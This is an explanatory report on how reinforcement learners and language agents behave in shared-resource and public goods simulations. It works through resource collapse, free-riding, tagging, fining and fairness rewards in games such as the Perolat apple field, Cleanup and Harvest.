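# Resource collapse, free-riding and sanctions in reinforcement-learning and language-agent simulations

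## Shared resources, free-riding and two kinds of simulated agent

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, a pasture or a groundwater basin, is hard to fence off and shrinks when anyone takes from it. A public good, such as a flood barrier, benefits all members of a group whether or not they contributed to it. Both tend to produce social dilemmas, in which each member gains by defecting but all are worse off if everyone does. Economists, political scientists and biologists have studied these dilemmas for decades, using theory, fieldwork and laboratory games played for money.

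Computer simulations of shared resources and free-riding also go back decades. Around 2017 researchers began to use deep reinforcement learners in these simulations. These are neural networks that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward in the game. From 2024 researchers put language agents into similar games, with a pretrained language model reading a text description of the game and choosing the moves. Groups of both kinds have exhausted shared resources and failed to contribute to public goods. Researchers have tried to restore cooperation in both with sanctions, which are penalties or rewards that one agent gives another in response to its conduct. Whether the similar results amount to one finding or two depends on how each kind of agent came to behave as it did.

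### Taking too much and giving too little

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) distinguish the stock of a renewable resource from its flow. In a lake, the stock is the fish already there and the flow is the new fish they produce. A smaller stock produces a smaller flow. The sustainability threshold is the largest total harvest that lets the resource regrow to its present level. If a group keeps taking more than this, the resource eventually collapses and no longer regrows.

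A fisher who catches an extra fish keeps the whole fish but bears only a share of the loss from a smaller stock. Economic theory predicts that each fisher will keep fishing as long as that share is smaller than the gain. Understanding this doesn't help much, because a fisher who holds back alone gives up the catch and still suffers the depletion that the others cause.

With a public good, by contrast, the temptation is to free-ride, which means enjoying the good while contributing little or nothing to it. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, use this contrast to classify dilemmas with many players. In a public goods dilemma, an individual must make a personal sacrifice to provide a shared good, while in a commons dilemma, a personal benefit tempts the individual to deplete a shared resource.

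This difference probably matters more for artificial agents than for people. In a commons, cooperating means holding back, so an agent that does nothing or wanders at random can look cooperative. In a public goods game, the same idle agent is a free-rider, even though its behaviour has not changed.

### The public goods game

In the standard laboratory version, each of N players receives an endowment of e tokens and decides how many of them, c_i, to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor a, which is greater than 1 and smaller than N, and divides the result equally among all players. Player i ends the round with

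π_i = (e − c_i) + a(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N)/N

The first term is what the player kept, and the second is an equal share of the enlarged pool. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven language agents play this game with e = 20 and a = 1.6. With those values, if all seven players share one pool, players who contribute everything or nothing receive the following payoffs.

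| Situation | Each contributor | Each free-rider | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven contribute | 32 | – | 224 |
| Six contribute, one free-rides | 27.4 | 47.4 | 212 |
| One contributes, six free-ride | 4.6 | 24.6 | 152 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 140 |

Each token in the pool becomes 1.6 tokens for the group, but only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, comes back to the player who paid it in. So a contributor loses about 0.77 on every token, whatever the others do. The lone free-rider in the second row earns 15.4 more than by contributing, while each of the other six loses 4.6. If all seven follow the same logic they finish with 20 each when they could have had 32. (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the two extremes as 52 and 40, because each of their agents also receives 20 tokens to spend on sanctions, and keeps whatever it does not spend.)

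The game also meets the formal conditions that Hughes and colleagues set for a social dilemma with many players. Each player does better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects (32 against 20) or when they alone cooperate (32 against 4.6). The conditions also require at least one of two temptations to defect, and this game has both. A player does better by defecting when few others cooperate, which is called "fear" (20 against 4.6), and when most others cooperate, which is called "greed" (47.4 against 32).

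The marginal per capita return is what a player gets back from each token they contribute. It equals a/N, the multiplier divided by the group size. A multiplier of 1.6 gives a return of 0.4 in a group of four but only 0.23 in a group of seven, so two experiments with the same multiplier can differ considerably in how much a player loses on each token contributed.

### What people do in these games

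Strictly self-interested players would contribute nothing from the first round. Real people do contribute at first, but without sanctions their contributions drift towards zero. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play in groups of four with 20 tokens each, for ten rounds without costly punishment and ten with it. Costly punishment lowers both the target's payoff and the punisher's own. In groups with fixed membership, the average contribution in the final round was 3.2 tokens without punishment and 18.2 with it. When groups were reshuffled every round, so that punishers had little reason to expect to gain from the target's better conduct later, the averages were 1.9 and 12.3. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, attribute the decline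 in contributions to imperfect conditional cooperation. Many people want to contribute if others do, but somewhat less than the others, so the average falls as each round's contributions become the standard for the next.

Punishment can raise contributions without leaving a group richer, because both the punisher and the punished lose tokens. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004), in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, point out that individual sanctions usually bring little or no net gain, partly because some of them hit high contributors. In one of the largest experiments to date, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) sampled 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. In their main wave, punishment raised average contributions from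 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody does. The effect on efficiency ranged from a 43% improvement in some settings to a 44% reduction in others, and the best single predictor of whether efficiency rose or fell was whether players could talk to each other. A claim that punishment "works" in a simulation should therefore specify whether it raises contributions or raises what the group has left after subtracting the tokens lost to punishment.

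Outside the laboratory, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented many fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that users sustained with their own rules, monitoring and penalties, though other communities failed to sustain theirs. In laboratory experiments, people who could choose between a group with sanctions and one without came to prefer the one with sanctions. The human baseline therefore depends on whether people can talk to and punish each other. Anonymous people who cannot do so tend to end up near the outcome predicted for selfish players, while people who can often do better.

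### Who pays for the punishment

Punishing free-riders creates another free-rider problem when it leaves the punisher worse off. Price, Cosmides and Tooby (2002), in *Punitive sentiment as an anti-free rider psychological device*, explain that punishment is itself a public good, because everyone benefits when someone disciplines a free-rider. Each person would therefore rather someone else did it. Benefiting from the order that punishment creates while leaving the punishing to others is called second-order free-riding.

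In the seven-player game, suppose any player can pay one token to take three from another, the ratio Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used. If all six contributors pay one token each to punish the lone free-rider, that player drops from 47.4 tokens to 29.4, less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. But a contributor who leaves the punishing to the other five ends the round with 27.4 tokens, while they end with 26.4. With only five paying, the free-rider keeps 32.4, slightly more than it would have earned by contributing. If all six contributors reason this way, nobody punishes the free-rider.

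An obvious remedy, punishing those who fail to punish, leads to an endless regress, because this punishment is also a burden and somebody would have to punish those who shirk it. Price and colleagues note that joint punishment eases the problem by reducing the burden on each person. They add that several evolutionary models have been proposed as solutions, though they saw no consensus on which was right.

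The design of a simulation determines how large this problem is. The problem disappears if punishing does not reduce the punisher's payoff, and it shrinks if agents have a reason to punish that does not depend on the material payoff. Hughes and colleagues took the second approach with inequity aversion, a preference under which an agent loses utility when others earn more or less than it does.

### Reinforcement learners and language agents

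A reinforcement learner starts with no information about fish, fairness or the other players. In the simulation by Perolat and colleagues, each agent is a neural network that receives a small window of pixels and estimates how much reward each action will bring, now and later. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes one at random, which lets it discover alternatives. After each step, the training procedure compares the old estimate with the reward received plus the best estimate for the new situation, and adjusts the network to narrow the gap. Each agent is trained separately on its own reward, so the other agents are in effect a changing part of its environment.

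Training is slow, and agents can behave very differently midway through it than at the start or the end. Each episode is a single play of the game, here about 1,000 steps, after which everything resets. The agents began by moving at random and left the resource healthy. They started to deplete it within each episode only after about 900 episodes, and the recovery began at around episode 1,500. Whether such agents cooperate therefore depends on when in training they are observed. Because the game resets, the agents also go through the collapse hundreds of times and can learn from the repetition, which a real fishing village could not do.

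A language agent runs on a model that has already been trained on a large body of human text, very likely including accounts of these same experiments. Developers have then trained the model further to be helpful and to follow instructions. In a 15-round game, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tell each agent the rules in a prompt, show it its own last five rounds and anonymised data on the other players, and ask for a decision and a justification. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed throughout, so an agent can change its behaviour only in response to the text it is given.

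Payoffs also affect the two kinds of agent differently. Training adjusts a reinforcement learner's behaviour to increase its reward, so if free-riding brings more reward, the agent will tend to learn to free-ride. A language agent instead reads about the payoff in its prompt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately did not tell the models what to aim for, and a model that earned few tokens faced no consequences. Whether it tried to earn more depended on how its earlier training led it to respond to a description of such a game. The incentive in the game is therefore at most part of the explanation when a language agent free-rides.

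The two kinds of agent have begun to overlap. *Reinforcement fine-tuning* trains a language model further on a reward signal, and *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes it as a central step in turning such models into goal-directed agents. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied ordinary reward training in two-player social dilemmas, and models that began with cooperative tendencies became opportunistic. This is some evidence that the two kinds of agent differ more because of how they acquired their behaviour than because of their type of network, which makes these hybrid agents especially useful for comparison.

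### When a finding counts as recurring

Because the two kinds of agent differ so much, similar curves are weak evidence of a shared cause. In this report, a finding recurs if the effect has the same direction and the same mechanism in both. It partially recurs if only the outcome matches, and it reverses if the effect runs in the opposite direction.

A test comparing simulated agents with people has to examine why contributions fall, as well as whether they do. In Fischbacher and Gächter's account, people's contributions fall because each person tries to give slightly less than the rest. Reinforcement learners' contributions might fall because the agents discover through random exploration that keeping their tokens earns a higher reward. The two declines could look identical, but the agents would behave differently in a group of steady, generous contributors. A conditional cooperator would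 give nearly as much as the others, while a reward learner would, with enough practice, exploit them.

The causes of an outcome are harder to establish than the outcome itself. With reinforcement learners, researchers can remove an action or alter the reward, retrain the agents, and see whether the effect goes away. With language agents, they can similarly vary the rules or the wording of the prompt, and they can also read the justifications the model writes beside its moves. These justifications are suggestive, but a model can write down a reason that played no part in its choice, so a controlled change to the game is stronger evidence.

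## Reinforcement learners in a shared apple field: collapse and recovery

Perolat and colleagues put groups of reinforcement learners in a field of apples, where the agents learned to harvest so quickly that they stripped it. The rules and rewards stayed the same, but with further training the harvest recovered as the agents began to remove one another from the game. It is unclear whether they were punishing greedy neighbours or just fighting over apples.

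### The apple game

The field is a grid of squares. An agent earns a reward for each apple it collects and for nothing else. A collected apple can grow back in the same place, and its chance of doing so at each step depends on how many apples remain within two squares. The last column below gives the average wait for regrowth if the number of neighbouring apples stays the same.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
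|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Apples regrow ten times as fast in a full patch as in a nearly bare one. A stripped patch stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) explain the dilemma in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* using the last apple in a patch. An agent alone in the field has no reason to eat that apple, except near the end of the episode, because leaving it allows the patch to recover. In a group, an agent that leaves the last apple may lose it to another agent, so each has a reason to take it first.

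Each agent in the original experiment sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side, with itself in blue and every other agent in red. It can move in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a beam. Training discounts future rewards by 1% per time step, so an apple collected 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as one collected now.

The time-out beam removes any agent in its path from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses reward directly, but the target misses the chance to harvest and the attacker spends time chasing and aiming. In a similar laboratory game for people, participants could instead pay a fee to reduce another player's score, which is closer to the fining beam that Hughes and colleagues later gave their agents. Perolat and colleagues considered the time-out beam more realistic because it affects play inside the game, not only the scores.

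### Four measures of a group

When an agent learns alone, its reward shows whether it is improving, but in a group, every agent can get better at harvesting while all of them earn less. Perolat and colleagues therefore proposed four measures of the whole group. Below, N is the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode and R_i the total reward of agent i.

- **Efficiency** is the group's reward per step, (R_1 + … + R_N)/T.
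- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, or 1 − Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| / (2N Σ_i R_i). It equals 1 if all agents collect the same amount. If one agent in twelve collects everything, it falls to 1/12, or about 0.08.
- **Sustainability** is the average step at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives a value of about 500, while a steady harvest that exhausts the field by step 500 gives about 250.
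- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play, meaning those not in a time-out. If twelve agents hit one another 120 times in an episode, they lose 3,000 agent-steps in total, and peace falls from 12 to 9.

The sustainability measure depends on when agents collect apples, not how many. A group that gathered a few apples at even intervals would score as well as one that sustained a large harvest, so the measure is of little use without the efficiency measure. Later researchers adapted these measures for other simulations, including GovSim, a set of resource games for language agents.

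### One agent alone

Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent on a small map, where an agent moving at random sometimes eats every apple. The agent's returns rose steadily, and it learned a nearly optimal harvesting policy for that map.

Without this control, a group might seem to exhaust its field because the learning method cannot handle delayed consequences. The lone agent shows that the method can learn restraint when the agent that spares an apple also gets the benefit. The comparison is inexact because the group experiments used a larger map, designed so that one agent could not strip it alone but several could do so easily.

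### Plenty, tragedy and recovery

Groups went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, tragedy and maturity.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful and efficiency was close to its peak. The agents found no benefit in tagging and soon stopped, so peace rose. They also learned to head for the densest patches, and sustainability was starting to fall.

By the start of the tragedy, the agents had learned "too well" how to harvest, as Perolat and colleagues put it, and they gave the field no time to regrow. In a typical episode at the worst point, they stripped the field bare by about step 500. They collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they moved at random.

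The harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500. When apples were scarce, the agents learned that tagging a rival let them take an apple the rival would otherwise have eaten. They then learned to do this when apples were increasingly plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

Ignorance of the consequences seems to explain only part of the collapse, since the agents destroyed the field after hundreds of episodes of experience. Untrained agents had preserved it because they were bad at harvesting. Every agent learned from its own reward throughout, yet for several hundred episodes that learning lowered everyone's rewards.

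### Why conflict helped

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a smaller effective population. An agent in a time-out cannot eat apples, so frequent tagging leaves fewer agents harvesting at any moment. The rest can harvest freely with less risk of exhausting the apples.

Groups trained with the tagging action disabled ended with considerably lower sustainability and often exhausted the field before the episode was over. So the recovery did depend on the tagging beam, and longer experience of collapse was not enough to produce it. But this comparison does not separate the effect of having fewer harvesters across the whole field from the effect of agents using the beam to keep others away from a particular patch.

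In a further experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the tagging beam to only one agent in a group of twelve. That agent learned to hold a territory. It moved over a smaller part of the map than the others did and tagged those that came near. It kept a healthy stock of apples inside its territory and collected more than any of the other eleven typically did, while they depleted most of the remaining map. Its position was nearly the same as that of the agent trained alone, because it could expect to eat later the apples it left now.

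Exclusion also made some agents much richer than others. When all twelve agents had the beam, inequality was greater on maps where walls divided the field into regions with a single entrance, which an agent could guard easily. The first agent to learn to shut others out took a large share of the apples. On a map with similar regions, its lead eventually faded, but where one region had denser apples, the other agents never caught up. On maps with extra entrances or no interior walls, learning first brought no advantage of this kind.

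Leibo and colleagues built this principle into two later versions of the game. In Commons Harvest: Closed, a single agent can defend a room of apples, which turns a hard group problem into several easier single-agent problems. Commons Harvest: Partnership requires two agents to defend each room, so each has to rely on the other to guard the entrance and to avoid stripping the trees.

### Sanctioning or exclusion

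The recovery probably does not show that the group learned to punish overuse. A sanction is a response to what the target has done, and the agents in this experiment had very little means of responding to past behavior. They all looked alike to one another, and their networks used only the current view, with no memory of earlier steps. An agent could react to a rival standing beside an apple, but not to whether that rival had spent the last hundred steps stripping patches or sparing them.

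Tagging also has different incentives from costly punishment, which groups tend to use too little because of second-order free-riding. Perolat and colleagues estimated the returns to taggers and non-taggers in groups with different numbers of each. After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers had higher returns than non-taggers whatever the mix, so the only equilibrium was for every agent to tag. But the average return was highest when seven agents did not tag, which means the agents tagged too much.

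Tagging intruders seems best described as self-interested exclusion, with conservation as a side effect. The agents never agreed on a boundary, and the beam removed careful and wasteful harvesters alike. However, tagging does respond to one kind of conduct, trespass, and a guarded territory works somewhat like private property. Perolat and colleagues point out that people have also divided resources into territories, both in real fisheries and in a laboratory game much like this one. If a group of language agents restored a fishery by penalising those who overfished, they would reach the same outcome as in the apple field by a different mechanism.

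### Whether the learning method matters

The recovery has been harder to reproduce than the collapse. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced both with the original type of learner, a deep Q-network. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts an agent's policy directly in small steps, the agents fell into the tragedy of the commons and did not recover, even with longer training and different settings.

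Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO agents get stuck because they learn only from their recent play. Once every agent is greedy, all of that play takes place in a ruined field, so the agents have little chance to learn what restraint would achieve. A Q-network can also learn from stored experience of earlier episodes. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing only the use of old experience. Their result still weakens Perolat and colleagues' broader suggestion that trial and error alone may sometimes be enough to sustain a commons, because the outcome depended on the algorithm even though the game and the incentives were essentially the same.

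The PPO agents did escape when Caftory and colleagues replaced the reward for eating apples. In their method, an automatic judge compares whole episodes on a group measure such as efficiency. A shared network learns to assign rewards to individual moves so that the better episode has the higher total, and the agents train on these predicted rewards. In one version, the network learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with neighbours on all four sides, although nobody had programmed in the regrowth rule. In the other version, efficiency improved but equality steadily declined until the researchers made equality part of the goal. They tested the method with five agents in this one game and present it as a proof of concept.

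Other recent work also gets better results by giving agents a common interest. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of fast simulations that includes an open apple field, compares PPO agents trained on their own reward with agents trained on a reward shared by the group. Those trained on their own reward mostly played selfishly and often earned lower returns. *Kant-Q* (2026) goes further by learning a single action for all agents in a simplified copy of the GovSim fishery. The lake holds up to 20 tons of fish per agent, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that capacity. Every agent caught 120 tons over the year, the amount each gets by taking 10 tons from a full lake every month. Because all agents must take the same action, none can catch more than the others, so the dilemma largely disappears, much as it did for the single agent in the apple field.

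The same word can refer to different measures in these studies, so comparisons between them need care. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) reports a higher collective reward (134.33) in an apple-harvesting game than two established methods for training groups of agents, MAPPO and QMIX. Its "Sustainability Index" multiplies total reward by equality and does not depend on when the agents collected their apples, so a high score is not evidence that a field lasted longer in Perolat and colleagues' sense.

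### Taking turns by a common signal

Agents can also avoid collapse without force or a change in their rewards. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) showed all the PPO agents the same arbitrary number, which cycled through a fixed sequence. The number was unrelated to the resource and served only as a shared clock.

Their game was a fishery with no spatial layout, in which every agent chose a fishing effort between 0 and 1 at each step. An agent could see its own previous effort and reward, but not the stock, the number of other agents or what they did. The same effort caught more when fish were plentiful, so a group that kept the stock high got more reward for the same effort.

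Danassis and colleagues worked out how large the fishery must be to survive complete greed. Let S be the stock at which the fish population settles if nobody fishes. If all N agents fish at full effort, they take a fraction N/(2S) of the stock at each step. When few fish are left, the remainder multiplies by about e, or 2.72, at the growth rate used in the experiments. The stock can recover only if

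(1 − N/(2S)) × e > 1

which requires S to be greater than about 0.79N. Below that size, full effort by everyone eventually destroys the fishery, and at 0.5N or less it does so in a single step. The experiments ran from about a fifth of the critical size to a little above it, with groups of up to 64 agents and eight repeats of each setting. An episode ended after 500 steps, or earlier if the fish ran out.

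The signal widened the range of fishery sizes that agents could sustain by 46% on average. In groups of 32 and 64, agents avoided depletion below the critical size only when they had the signal. It raised total reward by 258% on average and by as much as 3,306%. These percentages are large partly because agents without the signal earned so little in settings where they soon ran out of fish. When stocks were abundant, the gain dropped below 10%.

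The agents used the signal to take turns. In one group of four, two agents fished on the first and third values of the signal and the other two on the second and fourth. Without the signal, a group of four also sustained the same fishery, but all of them fished at every step with about 40% effort. When two agents had a signal with three values, each fished on a different value and both fished very little on the third, which gave the stock time to recover.

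Turn-taking divides the resource by time, as the guarded patches in the apple field divided it by space. Danassis and colleagues note that territories can increase inequality, whereas their agents maintained high fairness. However, agents trained with a different algorithm, DDPG, did not learn a sustainable policy in any setting, with or without the signal. The fishery also had no beam or other means of attack, so the study did not test whether turn-taking would last if agents could drive one another away.

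### Guarding the bushes again

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) returned to an apple field where agents could fight. It used Commons Harvest: Open, the undivided version of the game from Leibo and colleagues' Melting Pot test suite. In the game's original version, apples grow back more slowly than in the 2017 field. An eaten apple with three or more neighbours has a 2.5% chance of returning at each step, and one with a single neighbour has a 0.1% chance, which implies an average wait as long as a whole episode.

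Advantage Alignment changes how an agent learns from the effects of its actions on others. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's average in the same situation. Ordinary PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Duque and colleagues replace agent i's advantage at step t with

A*_i(t) = A_i(t) + βγ × H_i(t) × Σ_{j≠i} A_j(t)

Here H_i(t) is the discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages, the final sum is over the other agents' current advantages, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the weight of the new term. The new term favours actions that accompany gains for others if play has gone well for the agent so far, and actions that accompany losses for them if it has gone badly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way behaved much like tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last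 move.

The apple field had seven agents and six bushes. In the tests, five copies of a trained agent shared it with two greedy agents whose policies were fixed. The score was the average return of the five copies, scaled so that a random agent scored 0 and a baseline agent trained for a billion steps scored 1. Advantage Alignment scored 1.78 and 1.48 in two test scenarios, an average of 1.63, while the next best method averaged 0.94. Following the rules of a Melting Pot contest, Duque and colleagues chose the best of ten training runs and evaluated it 100 times, so 1.63 is the score of their best agent rather than a typical one.

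The agents' behavior depended on β. At β = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At β = 1, which gave the best test result, agents guarded their own bushes, zapped any agent that approached and ate with moderate restraint. At β = 2, most runs produced agents that rotated along set paths and left some apples on every bush. That policy brought the highest collective return of the three, but greedy agents could exploit it, and it did poorly in the tests.

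## Free-riding and fairness rewards in Cleanup and Harvest

In the 2017 apple-field simulation, agents were rewarded only for their own apples, both when they stripped the field and when they later restored it. Hughes and colleagues added inequity aversion to the reward and tested this in Cleanup, a public goods game, and Harvest, a commons game. A dislike of earning more than others solved Cleanup, and a dislike of earning less helped in Harvest, but neither did much in the other game.

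### Two games with a fining beam

Both games put five agents on a grid for 1,000 steps. Each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 squares and earns a reward of 1 for every apple it eats.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but their growth depends on a river elsewhere on the map. Waste builds up in the river until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and they stop growing when it reaches 40%. Every episode begins at that level, so no agent can eat until one leaves the field and clears some waste. Cleaning earns no reward, and the agents who stayed in the field can eat the new apples before the cleaner gets back.

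Harvest is similar to the 2017 apple field game, but its highest regrowth rate is half as high. An eaten apple has a 5% chance per step of growing back if three or more apples remain within two squares, 2% if two remain, 0.5% if one remains and no chance if none do. Some apples link one patch to the next, so a group has to leave those and eat from the dense areas.

In both games, agents can fire a fining beam. A hit subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, for a total loss equal to the reward from 51 apples. A miss subtracts nothing. This 1-to-50 ratio is far harsher than the 1-to-3 ratio in the public goods game described earlier. Unlike the time-out beam, the fining beam leaves its target in the game, so fines can save apples only if agents learn to change their behavior to avoid being fined.

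### Schelling diagrams

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots one player's payoff in an N-player game against the number of other players who cooperate, from 0 to N − 1. One line shows the payoff for cooperating and another shows the payoff for defecting.

The seven-player public goods game is a simple example of the dilemma. If k of the other six players contribute, a contributor ends with 4.57 × (k + 1) tokens and a free-rider with 20 + 4.57k. Free-riding therefore yields 15.4 more tokens regardless of how many others contribute, but each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes and only 20 if no one does.

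Cleanup and Harvest have no single action that counts as cooperating, so Hughes and colleagues had to create cooperators and defectors by altering the games. In Harvest, they made cooperators by preventing some agents from gathering apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they made free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the other agents a small group reward to encourage them to cooperate. They then trained agents under these restrictions, plotted the average returns for each mix of cooperators and defectors, and found that both games met their conditions for a social dilemma. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) later used the same kind of diagram to check that versions of the two games for language agents were also social dilemmas.

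In these diagrams, each agent chooses between two kinds of policy that the researchers selected. An agent in the unaltered game has many more options, such as cleaning occasionally or fining those who never clean. The diagrams show that there is a temptation to defect, but they are not enough to predict what agents with all these options will learn.

Hughes and colleagues also call both games "intertemporal", meaning that over a short enough period, defecting is always an individual's best policy. Eating an apple gives an immediate reward, while the harm from a dirty river or a bare patch comes later and falls on everyone. Other agents may therefore exploit a learner's cooperation, and the learner may never connect its own defection with the later loss.

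### Selfish learners in both games

The baseline agents used A3C, a method that trains a policy alongside an estimate of future reward, and each learned only from its own apples. They failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either game. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), selfish agents were trained with a different method, and the total reward of a group of five settled at about 0 per episode in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. A group gets about 400 in Harvest if everyone collects apples as fast as possible.

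Selfish agents can do better in smaller groups. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of selfish agents in Cleanup, and in all ten runs one agent cleaned while the other free-rode. Presumably a cleaner with one rival gets enough of the apples to make cleaning worthwhile. With four rivals it gets a smaller share, much as a larger group lowers the return on each token in the public goods game.

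The selfish agents also had the fining beam, but they had little reason to use it. Wei and colleagues' agents fired at each other often at first, when they were acting at random, but quickly learned to stop. In the apple field, by contrast, tagging a rival could immediately free up an apple.

### Guilt and envy

The fairness reward comes from a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. If r_i is the payoff of player i in a group of N, that player's utility is

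U_i = r_i − (α/(N − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} max(r_j − r_i, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} max(r_i − r_j, 0)

The first sum adds up how far the player is behind each player who has more. Economists call the dislike of this gap disadvantageous inequity aversion, and Hughes and colleagues liken it to envy. The second sum adds up how far the player is ahead of each player who has less. The dislike of that gap is called advantageous inequity aversion and resembles guilt. The weights α and β set the strength of the first and second aversion, respectively. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

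Suppose three agents have eaten 8 apples each and the other two have eaten 2 each. The table gives their utilities if all five agents have only guilt or only envy.

| | Apples | Utility with guilt only (β = 0.05) | Utility with envy only (α = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three richer agents | 8 | 7.85 | 8 |
| Each of the two poorer agents | 2 | 2 | −20.5 |

A richer agent is 6 ahead of two others, so its guilt is 0.05/4 × 12 = 0.15. A poorer agent is 6 behind three others, so its envy is 5/4 × 18 = 22.5.

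The formula compares payoffs at a single moment, which does not work in a game where agents eat at different times. An agent that ate an apple on this step would appear to be ahead of one that ate on the step before. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

e_j(t) = γλ × e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly past rewards lose weight in the running totals. On every step, an agent receives its ordinary reward minus the guilt and envy calculated from these totals. It can also observe every player's total.

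The smoothing helps to explain how a guilt weight as small as 0.05 can change behaviour. An agent is rewarded for an apple once, but the apple keeps counting towards its lead for many steps. In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues let the totals fade by 2.5% per step. At that rate, an agent that stays ahead of all four others gains 1 from eating another apple but loses about 2 to guilt, or about 1.4 after discounting at 1% per step. Each apple that one of the others eats reduces the leading agent's guilt penalty by about 0.5 before discounting. So once an agent is well ahead, helping the others to eat can bring it more reward than eating.

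To check the model, Hughes and colleagues built three small two-player games based on the dictator game, in which people decide how much of a sum of money to give a stranger. The selfish agents never pressed a button that moved, added or removed apples. Guilty agents gave apples to the other player, even from their own supply. Envious agents destroyed a richer player's apples, although they gained none by doing so.

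### Guilt in Cleanup

Groups of five guilty agents did far better than the baseline in Cleanup, but envy brought no such improvement. Two of the five guilty agents consistently cleared large amounts of waste, and the group collected many apples without using punishment.

Hughes and colleagues explain this by what each feeling encourages an agent to do. A guilty agent that is ahead soon learns by trial and error that cleaning reduces its guilt, because the others then have more to eat. An envious agent can fine the agents that are ahead of it, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive to them. An agent fined in the apple field learns at most that eating there led to a fine, and it could respond in many ways other than going to the river to clean.

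Guilt worked only when a large proportion of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are "quite exploitable". A selfish agent can eat the apples that the others make possible, and guilt gives the guilty agents no reason to retaliate.

Hughes and colleagues also offer a simple model of why numbers matter. Suppose that in the short term each cooperator earns c and each defector earns a larger amount d. If x of the N players cooperate, the average payoff is d − (d − c)x/N. A defector with guilt weight b loses b times its lead over that average, which leaves it with

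d − b(d − c)x/N

This is less than c only if x/N is greater than 1/b. With b = 2, for example, more than half the group must already be cooperating before defection stops being the better choice. Guilt can therefore sustain cooperation more easily than it can start it. Hughes and colleagues argue that early training produces several cooperators for guilt to build on in Cleanup, but not in Harvest.

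### Envy in Harvest

In Harvest, even a group made up entirely of guilty agents improved only slightly on the baseline. Envy had a much larger effect, and it worked even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the over-harvesters, and the group's harvest became sustainable.

The earlier example shows why an envious agent is willing to give up some of its own payoff to fine another. If one of the two poorer agents fines a richer one, its own payoff drops from 2 to 1 and its target's from 8 to −42. Its envy falls from 22.5 to 18.75, so its utility rises from −20.5 to −17.75. With these payoffs, fining raises the agent's utility for any α above about 1.3. The other poor agent benefits even more, since its utility rises to −13 with no loss of payoff. But it can raise its utility further, to −7.75, by fining a second rich agent. Each poor agent still benefits from letting the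 other punish first, but unlike the contributors in the standard public goods game, neither does better by refusing to punish.

Two fines reduce the five agents' combined reward from 28 apples' worth to −74. In training, too, apple consumption recovered much more than total reward because fines took away so much of it. Hughes and colleagues call this form of cooperation "grossly inefficient" and compare it with the losses from punishment in human experiments.

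These fines are closer to sanctions than the tagging in the apple field was. An agent's running total reflects how much it has taken recently, so fining the richest agent tends to hit the one that has been harvesting fastest. But envy depends on wealth, so an agent that finds a rich patch and harvests it carefully will provoke it too. Envious agents have no rule about what conduct to fine, unlike the agents in later experiments that learned from their group whom to punish.

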